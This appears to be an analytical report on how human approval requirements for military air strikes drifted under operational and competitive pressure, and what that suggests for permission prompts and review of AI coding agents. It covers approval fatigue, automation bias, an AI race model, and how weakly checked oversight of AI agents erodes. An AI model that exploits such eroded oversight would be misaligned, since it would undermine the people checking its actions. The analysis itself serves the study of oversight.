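# How human oversight requirements drift under operational and competitive pressure

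## Rules of engagement, approval requirements and what counts as drift

An approval requirement is a rule that a named person must agree before somebody takes an action. Armies apply such rules to air strikes. People who write software with AI now encounter a smaller version when the program requests permission to run a command. Getting approval takes time, and the people who need it tend to have little to spare. Over months or years, people may loosen the wording of the rule, or keep the wording and do less of the checking it requires. American and NATO commanders repeatedly tightened and loosened their approval rules in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, which makes those wars good cases for studying the problem.

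### The layers of restraint on a strike

Much of that fighting was counterinsurgency, war against an armed movement that lives among the population and depends on it for shelter and recruits. Both sides need the population's support, so a bomb that kills two fighters and a family can leave the insurgency stronger. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who then commanded the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan until 2014), warned his troops against "winning tactical victories - but suffering strategic defeats" through civilian deaths. His order appears in *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). UNAMA, the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, produced the main independent count of civilian casualties.

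The law of war sets the minimum restraints on every force. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. Under the proportionality test, they may attack knowing that civilians will die, but not if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. These rules set no numerical limits. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, pointed out in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* that no table shows how many civilian lives a tank or a command post is worth.

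Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, where, against whom and how it may use force. They must always stay within the law of war, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2026) notes, but they may be much stricter, and small differences in wording matter. Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes*, a 2008 study of bombing in Afghanistan, found that US and NATO troops there used different definitions of the "hostile intent" that justifies a defensive strike. NATO defined it as "manifest and overwhelming force", while the US defined it as "the threat of the imminent use of force", and a US general explained that imminent did not have to mean instantaneous. American troops could therefore call in an airstrike in some situations where NATO troops could not.

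A commander may supplement the rules of engagement with a tactical directive, an order on how to use force in a particular campaign. McChrystal's 2009 directive allowed bombs and artillery against residential compounds only under narrow conditions, with an exception for self-defence.

Engagement authority is the power to approve a strike, and it is assigned to a stated rank or headquarters. For years the US military tied it to the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. If planners expected more civilian casualties than this number, the strike had to go to a higher authority. Adams (2017) describes the value as the maximum within a given decision-maker's power. A former senior military lawyer told BuzzFeed News that it determined who could approve an attack, not whether the attack could happen. The value was reportedly 30 just after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and as low as 1 in Afghanistan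 during the American troop build-up. For strikes above it, an officer might have to ask the head of the air operations centre, the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president, according to Frank Wolfe's 2021 article in the trade newspaper Defense Daily. The Pentagon dropped the value from its doctrine in 2018.

### One request, from the patrol to the bomb

Suppose a patrol comes under fire from a walled compound and wants air support. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), the American manual for air attack near friendly troops, gives the procedure.

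The ground commander makes the first check. The radio call "troops in contact" means the patrol is under effective fire, but everyone still has a duty to avoid civilian casualties. The commander has to weigh how old the information is, where friendly troops and civilians are, and whether a bomb is the best option.

If he still wants one, his air control party radios a request to an air support centre. Headquarters in between listen in and ask themselves whether they have something of their own that would do, such as artillery. They can refuse. If they stay quiet, their silence counts as consent, and the senior ground headquarters gives the approval. All of this concerns sending an aircraft; nobody has yet agreed to a bomb. (The manual has the opposite default for one rare and risky manoeuvre, steering a guided bomb to a different impact point after release. There, "silence is not consent".)

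When the aircraft arrives, the pilot talks to a joint terminal attack controller, a service member certified to direct air strikes. The pilot reports what weapons the aircraft is carrying and how much longer it can stay overhead. The controller describes the situation, then reads out a nine-line brief that includes the target's elevation, description and location and the position of the nearest friendly troops. The pilot reads back the elevation, the location and any restrictions so that either of them can catch a wrong digit.

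For the danger to civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give planners and controllers five questions:

1. Can I positively identify the target, meaning with "reasonable certainty" that it is a legitimate military one?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or serious environmental concerns within the weapon's reach?
3. Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will this attack injure or kill?
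5. Is that excessive for the expected advantage, and do I need to take the decision to the next level of command?

A formal casualty estimate is a separate, slower process. Only a certified analyst may make one, and a commander at the level named in the rules of engagement must approve it. Guns and rockets up to 105 millimetres need no formal estimate, though the law of war still applies. Human Rights Watch found that when a patrol was under attack, the controller's own quick assessment was one of the few checks for the presence of civilians, and he often made it under fire.

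The approving officer is usually the ground commander who asked for help, because doctrine is meant to leave the decision with the lowest commander the rules allow to make it. If the answer to the fifth question means that someone higher must approve the strike, he has to wait. If the bomb will land so close that a friendly soldier has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of incapacitation, he must pass his initials to the pilot to show that he personally accepts the risk to his own side. He then delegates his authority to the controller for this one engagement. The controller says "cleared hot", and the bomb, once released, usually falls for less than thirty seconds.

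Before a planned strike, staff may watch the site for hours or days to learn who comes and goes, model the blast, and have the pilot look for civilians before releasing the weapon. Human Rights Watch found no planned strike in 2008 that appeared to have caused civilian casualties, and apparently only one in 2007. The vast majority of known civilian casualties from air strikes came from unplanned ones. The extra checking surely helped, but planners also choose their time and target, unlike a patrol caught in an ambush, so the difference in casualties overstates what checking alone achieved.

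### The same requirement in a coding agent

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps without instructions for each. Say a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits a file and then needs to run the project's tests. In the manual mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user now sees a permission prompt, which is a request for consent to one action. The prompt shows the command, npm test, with a short description and four possible answers: yes; yes and stop asking about this command; yes and switch to a mode in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable) reviews actions instead; or no.

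The developer is in roughly the same position as the ground commander, wanting the job done while also being the check on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points to this double role and to two tendencies that make it hard to fill. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention among people who must approve many requests, most of them harmless. An agent's fortieth request to run the tests is less memorable than a patrol's request for a bomb. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking.

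Writers on both weapons and software classify human involvement by how close the person is to the action. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes "out of the loop" as the complete absence of humans from the process. For example, a developer who answers an agent's every prompt is in the loop. He is on the loop if he lets the agent run while he watches, ready to stop it, and out of the loop if he leaves it running unattended.

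These labels describe a person's formal role, but they are a poor guide to how much that person checks. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on autonomous weapons classed some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. Similarly, a developer who presses "yes" two hundred times without reading is formally in the loop, but may well catch fewer problems than a colleague who lets the agent run and then reads everything it did.

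### Four changes, and how to tell whether oversight eroded

Under a hypothetical rule, nobody may bomb a compound until the battalion commander has watched ten minutes of live drone video and agreed. In this example, ten of every hundred requests concern a compound with civilians in view of the drone, and a commander who does the job properly stops nine of those ten.

A **rule change** openly amends the written requirement, as when the general issues a new order that cuts the ten minutes to three. Anyone who can read the order can see the change. The commander may still stop eight if most civilians come into view early.

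**Practical drift** occurs when practice gradually departs from a requirement that has not changed. The order stays the same, but the battalion now has three fights a day. The commander begins to only glance at the screen, and later just asks the sergeant whether there is anything on it. He stops three strikes. The log still records his approval for every strike carried out.

**Delegation** moves the approval to a lower rank or to someone closer to the action. The general delegates approval to the captain whose company is next to the compound. The captain saw children at the gate that morning, and he refuses all ten requests on a quiet day but only four when his own soldiers are pinned down.

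**Substitution** replaces the human check with a different one. Headquarters installs a classifier to detect people in the video. It stops all ten over open ground but only five under trees.

Rule change, drift, delegation and substitution can overlap. Rule change differs from drift in that someone has altered the text. Delegation and substitution concern who or what does the checking, and either can result from an order or from habit. The commander who relies on his sergeant is an example of both drift and delegation, because nobody authorised the delegation.

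Erosion means a fall in the real checking that a requirement provides, whether by rule change or by drift, and restoration means a later recovery. In the example, the number of bad requests stopped fell by one in ten under the loosened order and by six in ten under the unchanged order. Delegation and substitution eroded checking on some days and not on others. A reader with only the orders and the approval log would rank these cases wrongly, because neither shows how many bad requests were stopped.

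That number is hard to get in practice. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who had been a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily about waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of US Central Command, to ask for permission to exceed the casualty cut-off. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". The requirement was formally intact, but the approval looks like a rubber stamp. Gersten did not see this as a failure, because in his view the system was rightly falling back on the commander's own judgement of proportionality. It is also possible that the rule screens out weak requests, since an officer who has to wake a four-star general may bring him only strong cases. The approval rate is consistent with all three readings.

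Casualty estimates can be checked only if somebody records the deaths that occur. Marc Garlasco, a former UN investigator, told the same newspaper that after ground investigations stopped in 2015, the military never compared the deaths it predicted with the deaths that occurred. A Pentagon spokesman answered that it is generally impractical to produce statistics on how well any one estimation tool reduces casualties. Larry Lewis, who had co-written a civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He seems to be right, since he could already see differences between predicted and actual harm.

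Drift also requires a change from earlier practice. American and British planners told Human Rights Watch that troops in unexpected contact were usually instructed to withdraw without an air strike if they could, yet several cases suggested that troops sometimes called for bombs without following this instruction. This gap between instruction and practice was drift only if troops had once followed the instruction more closely.

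### Operational and competitive pressure

Operational pressure comes from the speed of the work, the workload and the danger to one's own side. Adams notes that a decision on a strike above the cut-off value could take days when the operators had minutes. Danger matters at least as much. In an article that the ICRC reprints, David Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda recalled that by the end of the first year of McChrystal's directives, there was substantial concern on the ground that efforts to spare civilians were limiting the troops' ability to protect themselves. A developer answering permission prompts is rarely in physical danger, so the pressure there comes mostly from speed and volume.

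Competitive pressure arises when a rival, which in war is the enemy, gains by skipping a check. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in Defense Daily that a standard of zero civilian casualties against Islamic State gave the enemy "the gift of time". US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained more bluntly of "stupid rules of engagement" at a March 2026 news conference that Human Rights Watch criticised. An AI company faces this pressure from another company whose agent interrupts its users less often and finishes sooner.

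The two kinds of rivalry differ in who bears the consequences of a skipped check. A counterinsurgent army that bombs carelessly loses some of the support it is fighting for, which gives its commanders a reason to tighten the rules again. A software company suffers a comparable loss only if the harm reaches its customers, or if a court or regulator makes it pay for the damage.

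## Theories of why safeguards weaken and what restores them

Pressure gives people a reason to skip checks, but they do not always skip them, and sometimes they restore checks that had lapsed. Researchers have tried to explain this pattern by working backwards from industrial and military accidents, studying how the US Congress supervises government agencies, or building a mathematical model of a race. They disagree about whether people inside an organisation can see a safeguard weakening.

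### The pull of cost and effort

Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), pictured a workplace as a space with three boundaries. Crossing one bankrupts the firm, crossing another gives staff more work than they can do, and crossing the third leads to an accident.

Instructions never settle everything, so workers have some freedom in how they do the job. They constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen likened to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Workers keep the variations that save effort, and managers encourage those that save money. Both kinds of variation move the work away from overwork and bankruptcy, and so, over time, toward the boundary where accidents happen, although nobody intends it.

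Safeguards often weaken without anyone noticing. Hazardous work usually has several layers of protection, so a person who skips one sees no effect as long as the others hold. How dangerous the shortcut is depends on what people elsewhere have skipped. A battalion commander who only glances at the drone video may be counting on the pilot to look properly, while the pilot counts on him. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to decisions about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetables. The people who made these decisions were each trying to save money in their own part of the business, and none of them could see the whole. He thought it pointless to blame the last person in such a chain, since somebody else's ordinary slip would otherwise very likely have caused the accident later.

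Rasmussen doubted the usual remedies. When engineers widen a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to save money and effort, but only while someone keeps them going. He had more hope for showing people where safe operation ends and letting them learn to work near that limit. By this reasoning, a general's stern reminder about air strikes should wear off, but regularly telling approvers which of their approvals killed civilians should have a more lasting effect.

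### Getting used to the warning signs

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which people did notice. NASA's design goal was for the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, never to fail. The course text *Rasmussen and practical drift* reports that the seals came back damaged from 14 of the 24 flights before January 1986, and that engineers tracked the damage. Since no flight had ended in disaster, people increasingly felt that the damage was not dangerous, and managers signed waivers that let the shuttle keep flying. Then Challenger took off on an unusually cold day, the seals failed completely, and the crew of seven died.

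Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Each safe return counted as evidence that the damage was acceptable, so the next case looked ordinary even though it was far outside NASA's own rules. The waivers show that managers were still reviewing the problem. This erosion is hard to spot from outside because an organisation can hold every meeting and collect every signature while it gradually accepts greater risks. An officer who approves air strikes might read each request carefully and still approve strikes in his tenth month that he would have refused in his first.

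If Vaughan is right, a long run without accidents weakens a safeguard, and an accident brings people back to the original standard, though perhaps not permanently. The investigation of the 2003 Columbia disaster suggested that NASA had drifted in the same way again. Foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on earlier flights without catastrophe, and staff had come to treat this as a maintenance issue.

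### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

Scott Snook, an organisational theorist, introduced the term practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book about the shooting down of two American helicopters by American fighters over Iraq. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) sets out Snook's explanation. Rule-writers plan for the worst case and write too many rules, partly because nobody wants to be blamed for an accident that laxer rules allowed. The people who follow the rules mostly work in ordinary conditions, where many of the steps are pointless. Each group drops the steps it does not need and settles into a routine that works well, and each day without trouble makes that routine feel more like the proper way to do the job.

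Eventually a rare situation arises in which the groups depend on one another. Each has stopped following the written rules but assumes that the others still follow them, and the system fails. The rule-writers then add more rules, which fit ordinary days even worse, and the cycle starts again.

On 14 April 1994, two F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, where an international coalition was enforcing a no-fly zone to protect the Kurds. All 26 people on board died. An AWACS, a large radar plane, was watching the airspace and directing traffic. Written orders told fighter pilots to report any unidentified aircraft to the officer on board the AWACS who had the authority to stop an attack. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the pilots told the radar controllers twice about two unknown contacts,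 but nobody mentioned friendly helicopters. The pilots could not identify the aircraft electronically, and each made a single pass, probably too fast and too far away to see any markings. The lead pilot took the aircraft for Iraqi Hind helicopters, his wingman did not say that he was unsure, and they fired without reporting to the officer who could have stopped them.

Much of this fits Snook's account. The fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, so the pilots expected to find no friendly aircraft there. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the helicopters had an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The radar controllers also took a shortcut. When an aircraft entered the zone, one controller was supposed to hand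 it over to another, but they did not normally do this for helicopters, which usually stayed close to the border. That day the Black Hawks flew on toward Irbil, deep inside the zone, and the controller responsible for the zone did not know they were there.

A representative of the accident board told GAO that it "may not have been common practice" for pilots to make the skipped report. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an AWACS order to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft, and the director of operations had responded by repeating the reporting requirement orally. That attempt to restore the rule failed within days, so Rasmussen's doubts about reminders look justified here.

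The pilots also had a competitive reason to hurry. Officials told GAO that the rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had become unusually intense, and one thought it might explain the rush to shoot. F-16s were due in the zone soon and could have taken the credit. The pilots had no other reason to hurry, since the helicopters posed no threat to the F-15s.

Leveson and colleagues dispute parts of Snook's account. He attributed the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that hampered communication between the two controllers. They answer that the controllers normally kept control of helicopters instead of handing them over, even when sitting side by side. They also found that nobody had ever written a procedure for handling helicopters in the zone, in which case the controllers had little to drift from. Some pilots may never have learned the full rules of engagement, because briefings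 had simplified them. A year earlier Sheila Widnall, the Air Force Secretary, had written of such missions that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient". Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, called that judgement "fatally inaccurate". Practical drift therefore seems to explain part of the failure, while another part came from requirements that had never properly existed.

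Within 24 hours of the shootdown, commanders had changed the rules of engagement and added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule. The military went on to take hundreds of corrective actions, the accumulation of new rules that Snook would expect. But adding the flight times was closer to what Rasmussen recommended, because it helped pilots see where the danger was with almost no extra effort.

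### Inspections and complaints

Supervisors might have caught these problems in either of two ways. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which is about how Congress oversees the agencies to which it delegates work, calls them police patrols and fire alarms. On a police patrol, the supervisor looks for trouble by inspecting a sample of what the agency does. With a fire alarm, the supervisor sets up procedures that let outsiders complain, and otherwise waits. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress prefers fire alarms and has good reason to. Patrols spend much of their time on conduct that turns out to be fine, while with fire alarms the complainants do the searching at their own expense. A Congress that inspects little may therefore be supervising quite well. The terms are still in use, and the Congressional Research Service's oversight manual (2026) has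 a section on them.

This complicates the idea of erosion, because a drop in routine checking does no harm if complaints make up for it. But victims have to know that they were harmed and by whom, and they have to reach somebody who will act. A villager whose house was bombed may be unable to do any of this. American and UN counts of civilian deaths differed. The user of a coding agent will complain about a deleted file but cannot complain about a leaked password he has not discovered. Oversight is therefore likely to recover after loud complaints and stay weak where nobody complains.

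In the Black Hawk case both methods failed. Helicopter pilots testified that, six months before the shootdown, they had complained that fighters kept locking their radar onto them and had argued for an urgent fix to let the two groups talk by radio. New radios arrived only after the shootdown. The task force commander carried out a kind of patrol by riding in the helicopters and attending briefings for F-16 pilots. He saw the helicopter schedule at those briefings and assumed that every squadron received it, but the F-15 squadron, whose pilots needed it on 14 April, did not.

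### A race in which safety costs speed

The theories built on accidents treat the erosion of safeguards mostly as gradual and unintended. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models people who choose it knowingly. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

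A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, the team does not mind losing to the rival, and at e = 1, it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, their own included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Among n equal teams that happens with probability 1/n, so the cut costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

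s = μ / (en)

Teams choose complete safety if μ is at least as large as en, their level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, it ends in disaster four times in five. If the two rivals halve their enmity, they both choose complete safety.

The bitter rivals face more risk when they know more about one another. The risk rises from one-half to two-thirds once each knows the other's capability as well as its own, because a leader with a close competitor cuts corners to stay ahead.

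Armstrong and colleagues expect a real race to reach this point by a ratchet, as each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others. A safety campaign would be useless, because no team misjudges the risk at any stage. It helps to have fewer teams, less enmity, agreements between teams, and technologies in which taking risks brings little advantage. The model covers a single race with a permanent winner, so no team can learn from an accident and tighten its precautions afterwards. Wars and software markets go on for years, so restoring safeguards is at least possible there.

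### Conflicting advice, and the trouble with hindsight

These theories imply conflicting remedies for a safety officer. If Rasmussen and Snook are right that people cannot see the erosion, she should make it visible. If Vaughan is right that people see the signs but misread them, she should bring in someone who still judges by the original standard. If the race model is right, everyone already understands the risk, and she needs an agreement or a higher authority. One way to test these explanations would be to show approvers the harm they had let through and change nothing else. If their checking recovered, ignorance was a large part of the problem.

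The theories also differ on rules. Snook expects extra rules added after an accident to help cause the next one. In the race model, a rule that binds every team nearly solves the problem. Both could be right, since a rule that fits the work badly can still stop a race if somebody enforces it.

A more general objection to all explanations by drift is that people fit them to events afterwards. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. An investigator who starts from an accident will always find broken rules, because people break rules every day. Rasmussen himself made much the same point, writing that nobody follows instructions to the letter and that civil servants who want to disrupt their own offices do it by working according to the rules. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, goes further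 and says that drift is normally "a drift to success", in which people learn to handle what the rule-writers did not foresee. Even Bisbey, who wants to build on Snook's theory, concedes that all the information about practical drift so far comes from studies of accidents.

The Black Hawk case is vulnerable to this objection. An Air Force official said that the investigations had identified more than 130 mistakes, and almost any theory will fit some of them. Leveson and colleagues write that the habit of not handing over helicopters had "probably" evolved for efficiency, but nobody had measured it. The pilots' explanations changed within a week, once they faced possible criminal charges.

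Some of the evidence, however, predates the accident. The director's oral reminder and a safety meeting held after a series of close calls both came about a week before the shootdown, so people there had identified a discipline problem without hindsight. A proper test of drift would count the bad requests that approvers stop each month under an unchanged rule, and compare units that later have accidents with units that do not. Until that is done, drift is a reasonable forecast of what happens to safeguards under pressure but a weak explanation of any single disaster. The race model avoids the hindsight problem only because it was not fitted to any events.

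### What a review appears to be worth

Simple arithmetic shows how an organisation can abandon a worthwhile check even when nobody is lazy or reckless. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 requests from an AI agent, 2 of them harmful. She spends two minutes on each request and catches 80% of the harmful ones. The review takes about 33.3 hours and prevents 1.6 harms on average. It is worthwhile if preventing one harm is worth more than about 21 hours of work (33.3 ÷ 1.6).

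If the organisation notices only a fifth of the harms that occur, it would notice 0.4 harms per thousand requests without the review and 0.08 with it. The review would then appear to prevent only 0.32 harms per thousand requests, so the apparent break-even would rise to about 104 hours.

If a harm really takes up 60 hours, the review saves 96 hours for 33 hours of work. A manager who goes by what he can see will think it saves 19 hours and cancel it. The reviewer could show him the requests she refused, but nobody finds out what those requests would have done.

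The 80% catch rate may also be too generous. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for errors that get past both a machine and its checker. Let b be the chance that the machine makes an error in a given case, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that an error escapes is:

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both the reviewer and the agent. It increases if the reviewer reads the agent's verdict before forming her own view, which is one route to automation bias. Suppose she caught 80% of planted errors but misses 40% of the agent's own errors, instead of 20%. She then prevents 1.2 harms, and the true break-even is about 28 hours.

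At the original 80%, a rival that does no review saves 33 hours on every thousand requests but allows 1.6 more harms, at a loss of 60 hours each, or 96 hours in total. The rival would fall behind if it bore the whole loss, but if four-fifths of it falls on other people, the rival loses only 19 hours and comes out 14 hours ahead. The careful firm then has a reason to cut its own review to one minute per request, whatever its manager believes about the harm. Better records would correct the manager's mistake about the value of the review but would not remove the rival's advantage, which doesn't depend on a mistake.

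### When military experience should carry over to AI

Armies and AI companies both have people who approve actions under pressure, but that alone does not make one a guide to the other. The comparison should hold to the extent that AI meets four conditions:

1. The cost of checking is visible, and people feel it at once.
2. The harm that checking prevents comes late or stays hidden.
3. Somebody has the authority to tighten the requirement again.
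4. That somebody has a reason of self-interest to do it.

Safeguards are likely to weaken when their burdens are visible and the harm from relaxing them is hidden, and they are likely to be restored when someone has both the authority to do so and a self-interest in it. Where AI meets only the conditions for weakening, its safeguards will probably erode much as safeguards did in the wars, and recover less.

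The burden of checking is as obvious to a developer who keeps stopping to answer prompts as it is to a patrol waiting for a bomb. The harm from weaker checking is harder to see in some kinds of work than in others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, point out that software is unusual because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. The military comparison is therefore weak when an agent breaks a test, because the damage shows within seconds. It is much stronger for a flawed contract, or for a security hole that goes unnoticed in a program for a year.

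Authority varies even more. An ISAF commander could change the directive for his whole force, and Neta Crawford traces several such changes in her account of the war in Afghanistan. A company that governs every agent in a system has similar power. Reid and colleagues observe that when several organisations run agents on a shared platform under agreed rules, none can control the whole system alone. The open internet has no central authority. The military record is therefore a better guide to a bank's internal agents than to agents that deal with strangers' agents online.

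Self-interest is the condition AI companies are most likely to lack. A hospital whose agent corrupts its own patient records has a reason to tighten its checks, as McChrystal had in Afghanistan, but the company that sold the agent may not. A company's interest also depends on what its competitors have to do. If a regulator made every firm in the example spend the 33 hours, reviewing would no longer put the careful firm at a disadvantage. That firm might well support the requirement, even though it could not adopt it alone without falling behind.

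## Afghanistan, 2007–2020: how the rules on air strikes were tightened and loosened

In the early years of the war in Afghanistan, fairly junior headquarters could authorise very large bombs. *Air Power in Afghanistan* (Perkins, 2014), a report for the charity Action on Armed Violence, describes loosely written targeting orders and rules of engagement that commanders interpreted liberally to give troops under fire the best chance of surviving. Some aircraft took off with more bombs than they could land with, so pilots had to drop some before returning.

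Between 2007 and 2013 ISAF's commanders tightened the rules on air strikes several times, and in 2017 the US removed one of the main limits that remained. ISAF published parts of its directives, so outsiders can see how the wording changed from one commander to the next.

### The first directives, 2007 and 2008

By July 2007 air strikes had killed far more civilians than in the whole of 2006, and President Hamid Karzai was complaining in public. The US and NATO announced that they would use smaller bombs, delay attacks that might harm civilians, and leave house searches to the Afghan army. General Dan McNeill, then the ISAF commander, also issued a tactical directive that year. According to *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid et al., 2016), the directive required troops to get a formal casualty estimate and advance approval before bombarding a place they were about to assault.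 It also discouraged strikes on civilian buildings unless nothing else would accomplish the mission.

*Troops in Contact* (Human Rights Watch, 2008) found that civilian deaths from air strikes fell in the second half of 2007 and rose again in 2008. The rise could have come from heavier bombing rather than weaker checks, since the US dropped about as many bombs in June and July 2008 as in all of 2006. If a check stops a fixed share of bad requests, doubling the number of requests will double the civilian deaths even when the check is as strict as before.

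On the night of 21 August 2008, a patrol of international and Afghan troops went to the village of Azizabad, in Herat province, to look for a Taliban commander. According to one investigation that Kolenda and colleagues cite, the tip came from a local contractor for US forces who wanted to get rid of a rival. The rival's militia ambushed the patrol, the patrol asked for air support, and the strikes killed between 78 and 92 civilians by UN and Afghan counts. US officials insisted for weeks that no more than five civilians had died. After a video showed the bodies of many women and children, a second American investigation raised the figure to 33. Karzai's chief of staff later called the episode a turning point.

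General David McKiernan, McNeill's successor, released a new directive on 2 September. He told reporters that probably 90 percent of it re-emphasised existing procedures (Garamone, 2008, *Directive Aimed at Minimizing Civilian Casualties*). He also said he had too few troops for such a large country, "so there is a greater reliance on air", which probably limited how much he felt able to change. In December he prohibited strikes on homes, mosques and other sensitive sites unless they were necessary to protect his force. On paper this was much stricter than McNeill's version, because accomplishing the mission no longer justified bombing a house.

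### McChrystal's directive, July 2009

On 4 May 2009, during a long firefight in Farah province, American aircraft bombed the village of Garani and killed at least 26 civilians. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, was already worried that civilian casualties were doing "an enormous harm", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*. Later that month he called for McKiernan's resignation and asked for "fresh thinking". US Central Command investigated the strikes and found them lawful, but the magazine reported that the command also recommended tactics that put avoiding civilian casualties first, unless troops faced a direct or imminent threat.

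McChrystal took command on 15 June and issued his directive on 2 July because, he said, ISAF would lose the war if it kept alienating the population. Troops could now bomb or shell a residential compound only in self-defence, when they had no other option, or under a few conditions that remain classified. Garamone (2009) describes the intended case in *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*. If Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, the troops could break off and wait them out instead of calling for aircraft.

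Officials said at the time that this was no departure from past practice. A senior Royal Air Force commander saw more of a change. In AIN's *ISAF Adopts UK Air Rules* (2009), he welcomed the principle, long followed by the British, that a pilot who has any doubt does not release the weapon. The officials were more accurate about the wording, since McKiernan had already banned most strikes on homes in December. McChrystal's larger contribution was persistence. He held town-hall meetings with soldiers, had civilian harm added to the morning briefings, and asked troop-contributing countries to change their training before deployment.

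The timing also suggests that the directive's text was only part of the reason civilian harm fell. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, found that the harm ISAF did to civilians per fight began to fall in late May 2009, more than a month before the directive. They credit McChrystal's emphasis on the problem, but he had not yet taken command. The shock of Garani, or of seeing a four-star general lose his job, seems to explain the first weeks of the decline at least as well.

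The directive also did not prevent a 4 September air strike in Kunduz province that hit two fuel tankers the Taliban had hijacked and killed 142 people. Because the tankers were not a residential compound, only the directive's general instruction to limit force near civilians applied.

### Courageous restraint

ISAF now wanted soldiers to hold fire when civilians might be in danger, even if the rules of engagement allowed them to shoot and even at some extra risk to themselves. It called this "courageous restraint". Joseph Felter, a retired Special Forces colonel, led the ISAF advisory team that helped explain the policy to units in the field, so he is hardly a neutral witness, although he and Shapiro describe the resistance to it at length.

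One example of ISAF's policy of restraint working comes from Garmsir, a district in Helmand, in January 2010. An angry crowd had heard a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, and people threw rocks and bricks at a cordon of US Marines, several of whom suffered concussions. The rules would have justified a stronger response, but the Marines did not escalate, and the crowd went home after learning that the Taliban had planted the rumour. In the following months, this battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the Marines where they were. One battalion's experience proves little, but it shows how accepting a risk could lead to help from villagers later, as ISAF intended.

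Many soldiers did not think this was a good trade-off. They faced the risk immediately, while any benefit came later and often went to others. The army had also trained and rewarded them for aggression. Nick Carter, the British general in charge of southern Afghanistan, proposed a medal for soldiers who showed restraint. The advisory team liked the idea and argued that "sometimes the most effective bullet is the bullet not fired". The proposal never gained much support within ISAF, and nobody created the medal.

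A company commander in the Rangers, an elite US Army infantry force, told Felter and Shapiro about a raid by another company in his battalion. The Rangers came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one was seriously wounded. They fired grenades, a machine gun and several rounds from a shoulder-fired anti-armour weapon, but the walls were too thick. They asked permission for an Apache helicopter overhead to fire a Hellfire missile. Headquarters refused and told them to withdraw. The commander said missions like this were the hardest to explain to men who felt that nobody was backing them.

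The refusal may have been what McChrystal intended, since his directive allowed strikes in self-defence when troops had no other option, and these troops could apparently leave. It is also possible that a nervous headquarters turned down a request he would have approved. The published account does not show which was the case, and the Rangers could not have known either.

Soldiers also blamed the directive for things it had not caused. On 8 September 2009 insurgents ambushed an American and Afghan patrol near the village of Ganjgal. The patrol called for support for two hours without getting it, and five Americans, eight Afghan soldiers and an interpreter died. Survivors believed the new rules were partly to blame. Army investigators blamed poor planning and weak leadership in the command post. Aircraft had gone to an operation with higher priority, and no one had reassigned them when the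 patrol got into trouble. The Army was investigating itself, but this explanation is specific and fits what happened. It did little to change the soldiers' minds. Their complaints about the rules went up the chain of command and in some cases reached members of Congress.

### How the rule grew stricter on its way down

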